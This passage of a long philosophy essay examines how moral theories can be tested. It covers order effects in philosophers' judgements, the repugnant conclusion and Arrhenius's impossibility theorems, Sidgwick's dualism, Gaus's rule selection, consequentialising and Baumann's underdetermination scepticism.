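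Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten such agents. When the agents in a group started with different rules, they usually ended with close to ten different results. Even agents who started with the same rule tended to drift apart, and having more intuitions made this worse, because each clash gave them another chance to choose differently. They reliably reached similar results only when they also considered the cases in the same order, resolved clashes in similar ways and agreed on which features mattered most.

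The model probably exaggerates the effect of order. Its agents never reopen a case once they have classified it, so their early verdicts constrain everything that follows, whereas a patient philosopher can reconsider earlier cases. Agents in both models also work alone, and arguing with each other might bring their views closer together.

### Order effects in philosophers' judgements

The models take the agent's starting judgements as given, but these may also depend on the order in which she happened to meet the cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that order influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

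A follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015), tested under favourable conditions whether expertise and reflection reduce bias. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases in random order. One was Switch, the trolley problem with a boxcar instead of a trolley. The other was either Push, a variant of the footbridge case, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

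These are the average ratings for all participants, where 1 is extremely good, 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad:

| Case | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The shift for Switch is 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such a small change. People were also more likely to give both cases the same rating if they saw Push before Switch (45%) than if they saw Switch first (24%).

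The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than the other participants. Participants in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer, but their order effects were no smaller. Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among ethicists may be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 of them.

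The wording of a case had an even stronger influence. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the outcomes were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the results and still suspect that some philosophers are expert enough to resist such effects. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the order effects.

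### What is left of the evidence

The average for Push stayed on the bad side of neutral in both orders, so the finding gives no reason to doubt every moral judgement. But the average for Switch crossed neutral when the order changed. Order seems to matter most where people are unsure, which makes it harder to choose between policies, because rivals like W and D agree about the easy cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't test promises, but a choice between 1,000 units of good and slightly more looks like a case where order could change people's judgements.

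The difference between 24% and 45% implies that at least about a fifth of the participants would have answered differently in the other order. Suppose the agent has a one-in-five chance of judging that one should keep the promise in case 2 only because of what she read beforehand. Her judgement would then multiply the odds against W by about 1.9 instead of 2.7, by the figures she used earlier to weigh W against D. It would still be evidence, but she would need more judgements of this kind to rule W out, and they would have to be free of the same influence.

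She might fall back on general principles, which Rawls also allowed as starting points, but the evidence on these is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers given one order and 46% given the other endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

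Reflective equilibrium won't reliably remove judgements that depend on the order of the cases, because it removes judgements that don't fit the agent's principles and other judgements. People who saw Push before Switch were more likely to rate the two equally, and equal ratings fit a simple principle such as "save the greater number". If the order misled them, it also made their views easier to systematise. Wide reflective equilibrium does better, since the agent can add the psychological findings to her background theories and trust order-sensitive judgements less. But she has to look at other people's answers to learn which judgements are order-sensitive, because she can't come to the same cases fresh in both orders.

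Defenders of the method reply that every inquiry has to start from what seems true. Physicists start from observations that are sometimes wrong, and they reject some of them when a good theory gives them reason to. The critics also rely on what seems true when they call an order effect a bias, because they have to judge that the order in which people hear about two acts has no bearing on how bad the acts are. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they assume philosophers would agree with this on reflection. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can lead to reasonable commitments even if people skip the initial filtering of judgements that Rawls wanted.

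This is a good answer to anyone who wants to throw out all moral judgements, because nothing would be left with which to assess a policy. But the comparison with physics makes the defence look stronger than it is. Two physicists with opposite hunches can read the same instrument and check it against a different kind of instrument. The agent can check her judgement about case 2 only against other judgements, which her colleague may not share either. The defence allows her to keep believing D after testing it carefully, but it gives her no reason to expect him to give up W if breaking the promise seemed obviously right to him from the start and he tests W just as carefully.

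## When testing leaves no policy, or more than one

The agent and her colleague each found a policy that fitted the judgements they kept. Sometimes an agent can find such a policy only by giving up a judgement that seems obviously right. In population ethics, for example, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that several very plausible claims cannot all be true. In other parts of ethics, two or more policies seem to pass every test.

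### Adding people and levelling up

The British philosopher Derek Parfit posed the best-known problem of this kind in 1984. Let a number measure how well a person's whole life goes, with anything above zero meaning a life worth living, and compare three populations:

- **A** has 10 people at 100.
- **A+** has the same 10 people at 100, and another 10 at 40.
- **B** has 20 people at 80.

Everyone in A is just as well off in A+, and the ten extra people have lives worth living, so A+ doesn't seem worse than A. B has the same number of people as A+, no inequality, a higher average (80 versus 70) and a higher total (1,600 versus 1,400), so B seems better than A+. It appears to follow that B is better than A.

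That may be acceptable, since 80 is a good life. But the same steps apply to B. We can add 20 people with a wellbeing of 32, then move all 40 people to 64. Each round doubles the population and lowers the shared level of wellbeing by a fifth.

| Rounds | People | Wellbeing of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 64 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10.7 | about 110,000 |
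| 20 | 10,485,760 | 1.15 | about 12.1 million |

This reasoning leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*: for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. W implies this directly because it depends only on the total.

In *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, Rocché presents the paradox as four claims that nobody can consistently hold together: adding people with good lives makes nothing worse, a more equal population with a higher average is better, "better than" is transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z), and the repugnant conclusion is false.

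The argument has a small gap, because "A+ is not worse than A" implies "A+ is at least as good as A" only if any two populations can be compared. Someone who denies this can refuse to say that the ten million people are better than A, but she still can't say that A is better than every such crowd. Suppose we add ten million people at 1 to A in a single step, and then put everybody at 1.01, slightly above the average. If A were better than this crowd, it would also be better than A with the ten million added, which contradicts the claim that adding them does not make things worse.

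Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, reports that Parfit came to doubt that claim where the added people are much worse off than the rest. That doubt blocks the single step, but it is less effective against a more gradual series that begins by adding people at 90 and then moving everyone to 96. This series reaches about the same outcome in 110 rounds.

### Repairs that break something else

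Several philosophers and economists have designed theories to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius reviews the main ones and finds a drawback in each. The figures for Ng's theory are Arrhenius's, and the other examples use simple numbers to show the same kind of problem.

| Theory | Example of what goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Maximise average wellbeing | Start with 10 people at 100. Adding one at −1 gives an average of 90.8, and adding ten at 50 gives 75, so adding the bad life is better. |
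| Yew-Kwang Ng: multiply the average by a number that grows ever more slowly with population | Start with one person at 100. Adding two at 1 gives about 92, and adding one at −1 gives about 94. |
| Theodore Sider: count the best-off person fully, the next at 0.9, the next at 0.81 and so on | Two people at 50 are worth 95. One at 59.5 and one at 40 are worth 95.5, despite the inequality and the lower total. |
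| Critical level: subtract 10 from everyone's wellbeing before adding up | Adding 100 people at 5 costs 500, and adding one at −20 costs 30. |
| Maximin: compare only the worst-off people | A billion excellent lives and one at −1 are worse than a billion and one lives at 1. |

Sider did not endorse his own theory, because it favours inequality, but he thought a satisfactory compromise might soon be found. Arrhenius proved that any theory of this kind that ranks every population by wellbeing alone must violate at least one of six plausible requirements, one of which is avoiding the repugnant conclusion.

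### A proof that no theory can pass

A defender of W can reply that the repugnant conclusion is true. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore gives a theorem that does not require its rejection. No ranking of populations can meet all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If everyone in a perfectly equal population is better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the equal population is better.
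- **Non-elitism.** It is no worse if one person at the top loses slightly and enough people further down rise to her new level.
- **Non-extreme priority.** A slight gain for one person does not outweigh the difference between excellent lives and barely good ones for some large number of people.
- **Weak non-sadism.** There is some amount of suffering such that adding the people who endure it is never better than adding people with lives worth living.
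- **Weak quality addition.** Whoever already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of horrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the horrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

W violates the last condition because enough barely good lives will offset any amount of horrible suffering in the total. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering, for instance, could accept the repugnant conclusion and still find this unacceptable.

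The proof runs in a circle. Number the levels of wellbeing upwards from the lowest life worth living.

1. Start with an enormous crowd at levels 1 and 2.
2. By non-elitism, this crowd is at least as good as one of the same size with some excellent lives and everyone else at level 1.
3. By weak non-sadism, that population is at least as good as the same excellent lives plus a group of people who suffer.
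4. By non-extreme priority, applied many times, the result is at least as good as one in which the sufferers rise to level 3 and some of the excellent lives sink to level 3.
5. By weak quality addition, with more help from non-extreme priority, this is at least as good as replacing the remaining excellent lives with an enormous crowd at level 3.
6. Everyone is now at level 3, and the numbers can match those in step 1. By egalitarian dominance, this population is better than the one at the start.

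The original crowd would then be at least as good as something better than itself. Most of the work in the proof is choosing population sizes for which every step holds at once.

One way out is to deny transitivity, so that "better than" can form a cycle, but this doesn't help someone who has to choose. Arrhenius reports that one can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to do, without relying on transitivity, and that in some situations every available act is then forbidden. A policy would select no act in those situations, just as D selects none for the agent who has promised to be in two cities at noon, although here the conflict doesn't result from anyone's carelessness.

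Another way out is to deny the proof's assumption that a finite number of slight steps connects a barely good life with an excellent one. But in related theorems about uncertain outcomes, the slight steps are changes in probability.

Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, and that we seem forced to accept that no moral theory can be justified. The first conclusion is hard to deny if such beliefs are true or false at all. The second is too strong, because the theorem excludes only theories that satisfy all five conditions. A theory that drops one may be consistent, but its defender needs a reason to drop that condition instead of another.

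It also limits how confident she can be in the five conditions. If she is certain of the background assumptions, the probabilities she gives to each condition being false must add up to at least 1, so her average confidence in the conditions can be at most 80%. If she is 99% confident in each of four, she can be at most 4% confident in the fifth.

### Reopening a rejected candidate

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and others agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, which many people had treated as enough to rule out W. They also agreed that we shouldn't doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, and that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion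 or W.

Their reasons differ. Some think our intuitions are unreliable here because nobody can picture billions of people, or because we are bad at adding up many small goods. We may also imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others doubt that the phrase is clear enough for anyone to assess the conclusion.

Critics in an online discussion of Spears (2021), *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for...*, complained that the statement looked like an appeal to authority. Dean Spears, who signed it, replied that it takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields. The critics have a point about the signatures, since signatures from people who already agree don't measure opinion in the field, but the statement's reasons still deserve an answer.

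Zuber and colleagues also cite Parfit, who late in his career called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because a strong argument may have an implausible conclusion. This helps W less than it seems to, because each of Arrhenius's conditions gets much of its support from the implausibility of denying it. If implausibility counts for little, the premises of the arguments that lead to the repugnant conclusion lose support too. The 2011 theorem is a further challenge to W. The judgement W rejects there is about horrible suffering, and is harder to attribute to an inability to imagine modest happiness.

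### Perhaps no theory will ever be acceptable

Some people conclude instead that no ethical theory can give acceptable answers to every dilemma while also being simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions, a view known as *moral indefinability*. Moral intuitions evolved under sometimes conflicting pressures to help small groups live together, so there is little reason to expect them to be consistent when we apply them to populations of billions. Moral concepts may also lack exact boundaries, as the concepts of a table and a desk do. We might then have to accept a theory that gives no answer to some important choices, or one whose principles change at an arbitrary number of lives.

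If the conditions conflict, a correct policy might still exist but violate a condition that human beings will never be able to give up. In that case, nobody could accept the right answer. We can infer from the conflict that one of the conditions is false, and that the correct theory is whichever one drops it, only if we assume realism or something close to it. If moral claims are more like tastes, a clash between five of them doesn't show that one is false, any more than a person's inconsistent preferences about food show that one of those preferences is false.

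Arrhenius's theorem covers every ranking of populations, including ones that no short principle could describe, so arbitrary exceptions only let us choose where to violate a condition. A theory can avoid the contradiction by giving no answer for some choices, but then it does not give us a complete policy.

### Sidgwick's two principles

Henry Sidgwick had the opposite problem. In the *Methods of Ethics* (1874), he examined three ways of deciding what one ought to do: egoism, utilitarianism and the rules of ordinary morality, such as keeping promises. Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, asks why only two remain. Roughly, Sidgwick thought that the ordinary rules are too vague and full of exceptions to be the self-evident principles they first seem to be, and that people settle the exceptions by looking at what promotes happiness. This argument rules out D but leaves W and S.

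Sidgwick thought both surviving policies rested on something self-evident. From the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's, so a reasonable person ought to aim at the general good. But the difference between one person and another is also real and fundamental. I will live my life and nobody else's, so it seems reasonable for me to care about how it goes in a way I don't care about other lives. Sidgwick saw that one can argue with an egoist who claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because then everyone else's happiness must be good too. This argument doesn't work against an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, because he makes no claim about what is good from that point of view.

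Suppose that in case 3 giving leaves the agent 10 worse off and the stranger 15 better off. W requires giving and S forbids it. The two would agree if keeping the benefit made her feel guilty enough to leave her 12 worse off. Sidgwick concluded that if duty and self-interest do coincide in this life, feelings like this must often be the main reason. But not everyone has them.

A reward after death would close the gap for everyone. Sidgwick, in *Hedonism and ultimate good*, credited Christianity with easing the long conflict between virtue and pleasure by moving the fullest form of both to another world. If God repaid the agent with more than 10, S would also require giving. Sidgwick could not establish this premise by argument. He also looked for evidence of life after death, and helped found the Society for Psychical Research in 1882, but found nothing that settled the matter.

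Sidgwick needed a hypothesis to avoid a contradiction, but he declined to say whether needing it was a good enough reason to believe it. He ended the first edition more bleakly, writing that without a solution "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos" (quoted in *The sanctions of utilitarianism*). Frankena (1974), in *Sidgwick and the dualism of practical reason*, agrees that morality needs some further assumption but doubts that it has to be a religious one.

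Needing a premise is poor evidence that it is true. And if God does repay everyone, W and S would never disagree in our world, but they would remain rivals because they would still disagree about a possible world without the reward.

Parfit gave one well-known reply in *On What Matters* (2011), where he argued that reasons of the two kinds are comparable, though only imprecisely. A person may have sufficient reason either to save her own life or to save several strangers, so both acts can be rational. But she does not have sufficient reason to spare herself a minute of discomfort when she could save a million people instead. This view is plausible, but it replaces W and S rather than choosing between them. The new policy permits either act over a wide range of cases, and the edges of that range are vague.

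Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that evolution undermines the case for egoism. Creatures that looked after themselves left more descendants, so people would find egoism compelling whether or not it was true. They would not expect evolution to produce concern for complete strangers, so they think the principle of impartial benevolence is more likely to come from reason. If they are right, the apparent self-evidence of egoism no longer supports S, and W prevails over S.

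In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) says the problem arises because Sidgwick's own method appears to support both sides. De Lazari-Radek and Singer keep the method but discard one of its results, so they have to show that the other is better supported. That is doubtful, because evolution could have produced sympathy for relatives and allies, and teaching and a taste for consistency could have extended it to everyone, whether or not impartial benevolence is true. A nihilist would use this kind of explanation against both principles.

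### A flute and a rule about promises

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen describes three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla made it. Each claim would seem strong if we heard it alone. Sen thinks that the principles behind them, which concern happiness, poverty and the right to what one has made, can all survive impartial scrutiny, and that there may be no way to rank them.

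Reasoning can still rank some of the claims. If a fourth child can't play, owns plenty of toys and did nothing to make the flute, he ranks last under all three principles. Sen argues that a partial ranking like this is often enough to identify an injustice, even if it doesn't determine what a perfectly just outcome would be.

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus turned this pattern into a procedure for choosing shared moral rules, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). Each person ranks the proposed rules and also ranks having no rule at all. A rule is *eligible* if everyone prefers it to having none. We then remove any eligible rule that is worse than another in everyone's opinion. Suppose three people are considering when to permit breaking a promise:

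| Rank | Ines | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | When it does more good | To prevent serious harm |
| 2 | To prevent serious harm | To prevent serious harm | To prevent serious harm, with a fine |
| 3 | To prevent serious harm, with a fine | To prevent serious harm, with a fine | Never |
| 4 | No rule | Never | When it does more good |
| 5 | When it does more good | No rule | No rule |

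Jon's favourite is not eligible, because Ines would rather have no rule. Everyone prefers the serious-harm rule without the fine to the same rule with it, so the version with the fine is also eliminated. Two rules remain, one that never allows breaking a promise and one that allows it to prevent serious harm. Ines prefers the first, while Jon and Kim prefer the second. Gaus has no further argument to decide between them and leaves the choice to social evolution. If nearly everyone around them already treats promises as unbreakable, Jon and Kim will probably do the same, because a promise is of little use unless both people understand it the same way.

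The procedure works only if people will settle for less than their first choice. D'Agostino, in *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, thinks this is the weak point, because in a polarised society many people may accept no rule except their favourite. Gaus concedes that some outlooks will have to remain outside the shared framework but hopes there will be few. D'Agostino regards their number as an open empirical question.

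### Does being selected make a policy correct?

D'Agostino comes close to answering yes, at least for social arrangements. He thinks there is no external standard for checking whether a process has produced a legitimate arrangement, so all that matters is how it came about.

That is a reasonable account of legitimacy, but not of which verdicts are true. The procedure removed Jon's rule because Ines could not accept it, which is not evidence that W is wrong about case 2. If chance events had led the three of them to the serious-harm rule instead of the strict one, their arguments and rankings would have been the same, so whatever led them to the strict rule was not a reason to think that promises are unbreakable.

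Selection can still change what people ought to do. If the children agree to toss a coin for the flute and Anne wins, it would be wrong for Carla to grab it, because she agreed to the toss. This is true even though the toss is no evidence that being able to play the flute matters more than having made it. In the same way, once Ines, Jon and Kim rely on a shared rule, breaking it may wrong the others even if they could equally well have chosen a different one.

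One could turn this into a single policy of following whichever eligible rule the local community has settled on. Its verdicts would differ between communities without contradiction, because local practice is part of the situation. That policy might be correct, but being selected would not make it correct. It needs a separate argument against W, under which people should follow the local rule only when doing so produces the most wellbeing.

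Sidgwick wrote that when duty and self-interest conflict and reason is divided, the stronger of two groups of non-rational impulses would have to decide. His agent has no procedure that others have agreed to, not even a coin toss. In case 3, someone with strong sympathies would give and someone more selfish would keep the benefit, and neither would have any better grounds for thinking that W or S is correct.

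## Rival theories that recommend the same acts

Sidgwick ended up with two policies and no way to choose between them. An agent could instead settle on a single policy without knowing why it is correct, because two theories can contain the same policy and still contradict each other about why its verdicts are correct. Parfit argued that the best versions of three of the main kinds of ethical theory are related in this way. Other philosophers claim that for nearly every theory, there is a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts.

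### Parfit's three theories

The theories that Parfit compares in *On What Matters* all require people to follow certain principles, but they pick out those principles differently:

- **Kantian:** the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- **Rule consequentialist:** the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
- **Contractualist:** the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

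Marius Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, notes that Parfit wanted to improve on the original theories, not to stay faithful to them. (This is not the Baumann of the desert driver.) The central argument goes from the Kantian theory to rule consequentialism, roughly like this:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
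2. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to will.
3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to will the principles that would make things go best.
4. Nobody has other reasons that decisively outweigh these.
5. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to will.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

The third step is close to true by definition, because Parfit calls an outcome best when everyone would have most reason to want it from an impartial point of view. Critics mostly attack the fourth. Suppose a rescuer can save either a woman stranded on one rock or five people on another. The best principles presumably require saving the five, so the woman must be able to will a principle under which she drowns. Parfit thinks she can, since his reply to Sidgwick implies that she has sufficient reason to choose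 either way. It is harder to believe that a mother has sufficient reason to will this principle when the person who would drown is her small daughter.

Critics also point to acts that seem wrong in themselves. Someone might say that the wrongness of pushing a man off a footbridge gives her a decisive reason not to will a principle that permits it. Parfit excludes this reason because the test is supposed to determine what is wrong, so relying on wrongness would be circular. She can answer that she objects to using a man's body to stop a trolley, and that this is a reason whether or not we call the act wrong. If the fourth step is false of even one person, the Kantian test may select different principles or none, in which case the theories no longer agree.

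Parfit brings in contractualism by arguing that if only the best principles pass the Kantian test, then for each alternative, somebody will have a stronger objection to it than anyone has to the best principles. Nobody could then reasonably reject the best principles.

Even if the argument succeeded in showing that the three theories share a list of principles, it would not show what is on the list. W is not one of the three, because it judges each act by its own results rather than by the results of everyone accepting a principle. If everyone accepted a principle of breaking promises for any slight gain, the damage might be large, so rule consequentialism could agree with D about case 2 and disagree with W. Parfit eventually rejected theories like W. According to Baumann's *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* (2025), Parfit considered his Kantian principle a form of contractualism, which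 makes some of the agreement less surprising.

### Turning D into a form of consequentialism

A consequentialist can produce agreement more quickly by taking a theory she rejects, identifying the features of acts it treats as relevant, and redescribing them as good or bad features of outcomes. Philosophers call this *consequentialising*.

To convert D, we can treat a broken promise as a bad outcome in itself, apart from its effects on wellbeing. We then need a weight that reproduces D's verdicts. D requires keeping the promise in all four of these cases:

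- **Case 2.** Keeping the promise produces 1,000 units of wellbeing and breaking it produces 1,001.
- **Accident.** Keeping a trivial appointment produces 10 units, and missing it to prevent an accident produces 5,000.
- **Strangers.** Keeping produces 100 and breaking produces 101. If the agent keeps her promise, five strangers will break theirs.
- **Tomorrow.** The amounts of wellbeing are the same as in Strangers, but if the agent keeps her promise today, she will break two others tomorrow.

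The table shows which act leads to the best outcome under different weightings:

| What makes an outcome worse | Case 2 | Accident | Strangers | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units off for each promise anyone breaks | keep | break | break | break |
| Any promise anyone breaks, which outweighs all wellbeing | keep | keep | break | break |
| Any promise the agent ever breaks, which outweighs all wellbeing | keep | keep | keep | break |
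| A promise the agent breaks by this very act, which outweighs all wellbeing | keep | keep | keep | keep |

A penalty of 10,000 would match D in this accident but not in a big enough one, so the penalty must outweigh any amount of wellbeing. Only the last weighting always matches D. That weighting is an odd theory of value, on which breaking one promise now is worse than breaking two tomorrow. The badness is also relative to the agent, since each stranger ranks his own promises first.

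Douglas Portmore stated the general claim in 2011 as the *deontic equivalence thesis*. According to this thesis, every remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same deontic verdicts, meaning verdicts about what is required, permitted or forbidden.

Our conversion of D fails when the agent has promised to be in two cities at noon, because D then forbids every option she has. A consequentialist permits any option that is at least as good as the others, and there is always one when there are only a few options and we can rank them all. Portmore's defenders could reply that a theory with such dilemmas isn't remotely plausible, and convert a version of D without them.

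The thesis also doesn't help anyone choose a policy. We could convert Ross's policy by giving broken promises a smaller weight, so the method works equally well for both sides of the dispute between D and Ross. Campbell Brown has argued that if consequentialists could copy every theory, consequentialism would be empty.

Robert Nozick called a similar manoeuvre gimmicky in 1974. Paul Hurley made the complaint more precise when he said that the ranking of outcomes can become an "explanatory fifth wheel". This seems right about our table, where we changed the weighting each time it failed to match D. Baumann replies that the need to look up the verdicts concerns only how people find the converted theory. Someone could have reached the same ranking by bringing her judgements about value and right acts into reflective equilibrium. That is believable for a modest penalty but much less so for the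 last row, because it is hard to see why anyone would adopt that ranking unless she already accepted D.

### Verdicts and reasons

Dietrich and List represent a theory's verdicts with a rightness function. They represent its reasons separately, as the features of options that matter in each situation and a ranking of combinations of those features. In D, the features that matter are whether an act breaks a promise and how much wellbeing it produces. In the converted version, the feature that matters is how good the outcome is relative to the agent. Apart from the dilemmas, both sets of reasons produce the same rightness function. Dietrich and List compare this to science, where two theories can fit all the same observations and still disagree about what explains them. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*.

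James Dreier thinks that ethical theories that recommend the same acts differ only in notation. W. V. Quine had made a similar suggestion about science. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book would appear to contradict the old one but would only use the words differently. Dreier argues that the idea of a good outcome is tied so closely to what we should do that consequentialists and their opponents differ in much the same way as the two textbooks.

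In *Skeptical Repercussions*, a chapter of his book *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann (2025) answers that people understand "good outcome" without any moral theory, whereas they don't understand "electron" without physics. The opponents therefore really do deny that only outcomes matter. This is convincing about Parfit's theories, because what everyone could will and what makes things go best are plainly different. Dreier has a better case about our converted D, because "breaking this promise now would be worse relative to me than any loss of wellbeing" seems to add nothing to "I must not break it".

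### Baumann's sceptical argument

If the disagreement about reasons is real, it may be impossible to resolve. Baumann adapts an argument that philosophers of science use against belief in electrons and other things nobody can observe:

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdicts.
2. Some of those rivals are equally believable.
3. When two rival theories are equally believable, one should withhold belief from both.
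4. So one should withhold belief from even our best moral theories.

"Rivals" here are theories that can't both be true, even though they contain the same policy. The argument is against moral realists who think we can know which theory is correct.

Baumann considers the first premise easy to establish, because there are recipes like the one we used on D. He also thinks the argument needs less support in ethics than in science. A sceptic about science has to find rivals in physics, chemistry, biology and so on. Moral theories usually aim to cover every case, so one suitable rival to the best theory is enough. New data often separate two scientific theories that used to fit the evidence equally well, but a new case can't separate two moral theories that agree about every possible case.

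Suppose the agent gives Parfit's Kantian theory a probability of 0.3 and rule consequentialism 0.1. Suppose also that the two theories contain the same policy. If her judgements about cases count as evidence for a theory only by matching its verdicts, each judgement is equally probable on both theories, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at 3 to 1 however many cases she considers.

Whether the theories are equally believable must therefore depend on something other than their verdicts. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, and it gives a good reason to reject the second premise for our converted D. The original contains a plain prohibition, while the conversion needs a ranking that changes with the person and the moment. The conversion also gives up much of what made consequentialism attractive, which is that doing what is best seems like it can't be wrong. Mark Schroeder points out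 that this idea loses its appeal once "best" means "best relative to me". Dreier answers that relative goodness is familiar, since a chess move can be good relative to one player without being good for the world. His example makes relative goodness intelligible, but it doesn't show that doing what is best relative to oneself can never be wrong.

Parfit's theories are harder to separate. They share the same principles, and their fundamental claims are about equally simple. Zhao's argument for simplicity doesn't help either, because it favours a single explanatory feature over many, and each of these theories has just one.

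Explanatory depth might be a better way to choose between the theories. In Parfit's argument, everyone can rationally will certain principles largely because those principles would make things go best. This suggests that rule consequentialism gives the deeper explanation. A Kantian can reply that explaining why people could will a principle is not the same as explaining why violating it is wrong. Suppose I promised to water your plants because you were going away. My promise may be what makes it wrong to let them die, even though your trip explains why I made it. So depth doesn't clearly favour either side.

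A sceptic could also deny that simplicity is a sign of truth. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen takes this view of scientific theories, treating simplicity as a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. Baumann thinks the view is more plausible in ethics than in science. Kepler's elliptical orbits were simpler than the older system of epicycles, and later evidence supported them, whereas appeals to simplicity have settled no comparable dispute in ethics. Consequentialism's simplicity doesn't persuade deontologists, but that is only weak evidence that simplicity is irrelevant. A better reason for doubt is that nobody can check whether simpler moral theories have turned out to be true more often.

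The first two premises are therefore hard to establish for the same pair of theories. We can produce a converted twin for almost any theory, but the twin will often be less believable. Parfit's three theories are believable, but they may not be equivalent, since his argument for their equivalence depends on one disputed step. Baumann acknowledges that it is "still a big if" whether Parfit has found the best theories and whether they are equally believable.

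The third premise looks safer. One objection is that there could be a true explanation even if nobody can discover it, just as the number of stars is either odd or even. But someone can accept this and still withhold belief, by being sure that one of the answers is true without believing either. Baumann also thinks the comparison with stars is poor, because we know why we can't count the stars, whereas moral explanations concern our everyday lives and it would be strange if they were permanently hidden from us.

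In the 2025 book he treats the third premise mainly as a question about disagreement between equally informed peers. Someone who stands firm has to make the strong claim that she can see which explanation is true when her peers can't, even though neither verdicts nor simplicity favour that explanation. But the premise applies only to theories that are *equally* believable. An agent who puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the Kantian theory can still lean towards it, even if she shouldn't claim to know that it is true.

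### What the agent loses

Parfit thought the agreement between his theories counted in favour of realism. Baumann replies that at least two of the three must be false, and that support from a false theory adds nothing to our confidence in a verdict. This is right if it means that the theories aren't three independent sources of support. But their agreement can still help the agent. Suppose she is sure that one of the three is true and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the theory at 0.5 required keeping the promise in case 2, she could be no more than 50% confident that she ought to keep it. If all three require it, she can be certain of this without knowing which theory is true.

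Converting D has no such benefit. Writing down the converted version doesn't make a defender of W believe it, so W is as probable as before.

Baumann, in *A New Position in Metaethics*, proposes that we believe the verdicts that rival theories share and suspend belief about what explains them. He calls this *constructive deonticism* and says he is torn about accepting it himself. On this view, people can choose between equivalent theories by convenience. Baumann takes an example from Jussi Suikkanen, who suggests using a consequentialist framework for climate policy and a contractualist one for small questions about promises.

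If an agent who wants only to act correctly knew the whole policy, not knowing the reason for it would never lead her to act wrongly. But nobody remembers a verdict for every possible situation, and people often work out what to do in a new situation from their idea of why other acts were right. Parfit's principles would cover new situations whichever theory explained them, while a list of verdicts copied from W would cover only the situations on it, which might not include how to treat a conscious machine.

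She also has to check that the agreement covers what to do after the act. Baumann discusses a president who could prevent a series of attacks by torturing a captured terrorist. Some philosophers think he should do it and would wrong the prisoner by doing it. Others think that if he should do it, it cannot be wrong. If only the first group thinks he should apologise afterwards, the two groups have different policies, and an agent in his position would need to know which is correct.

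If the policies are the same, she lacks only an explanation of why the policy is right. She can keep her promise to A without knowing why she owes it to him, but if B asks why he had to go without the larger benefit, she can tell him only that every theory she takes seriously required her to keep the promise.

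## Policies that nobody has yet formulated

An agent who cannot explain why her policy is correct may still be following the right one. She is worse off if nobody has ever thought of the correct policy. Suppose she has found a decisive objection to every policy in the philosophical literature except D. This supports D only if the correct policy is in the literature. When she had left Ross's policy off her list, she could add it and start again, but she can't do that with a policy nobody has formulated.

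### The best of a bad lot

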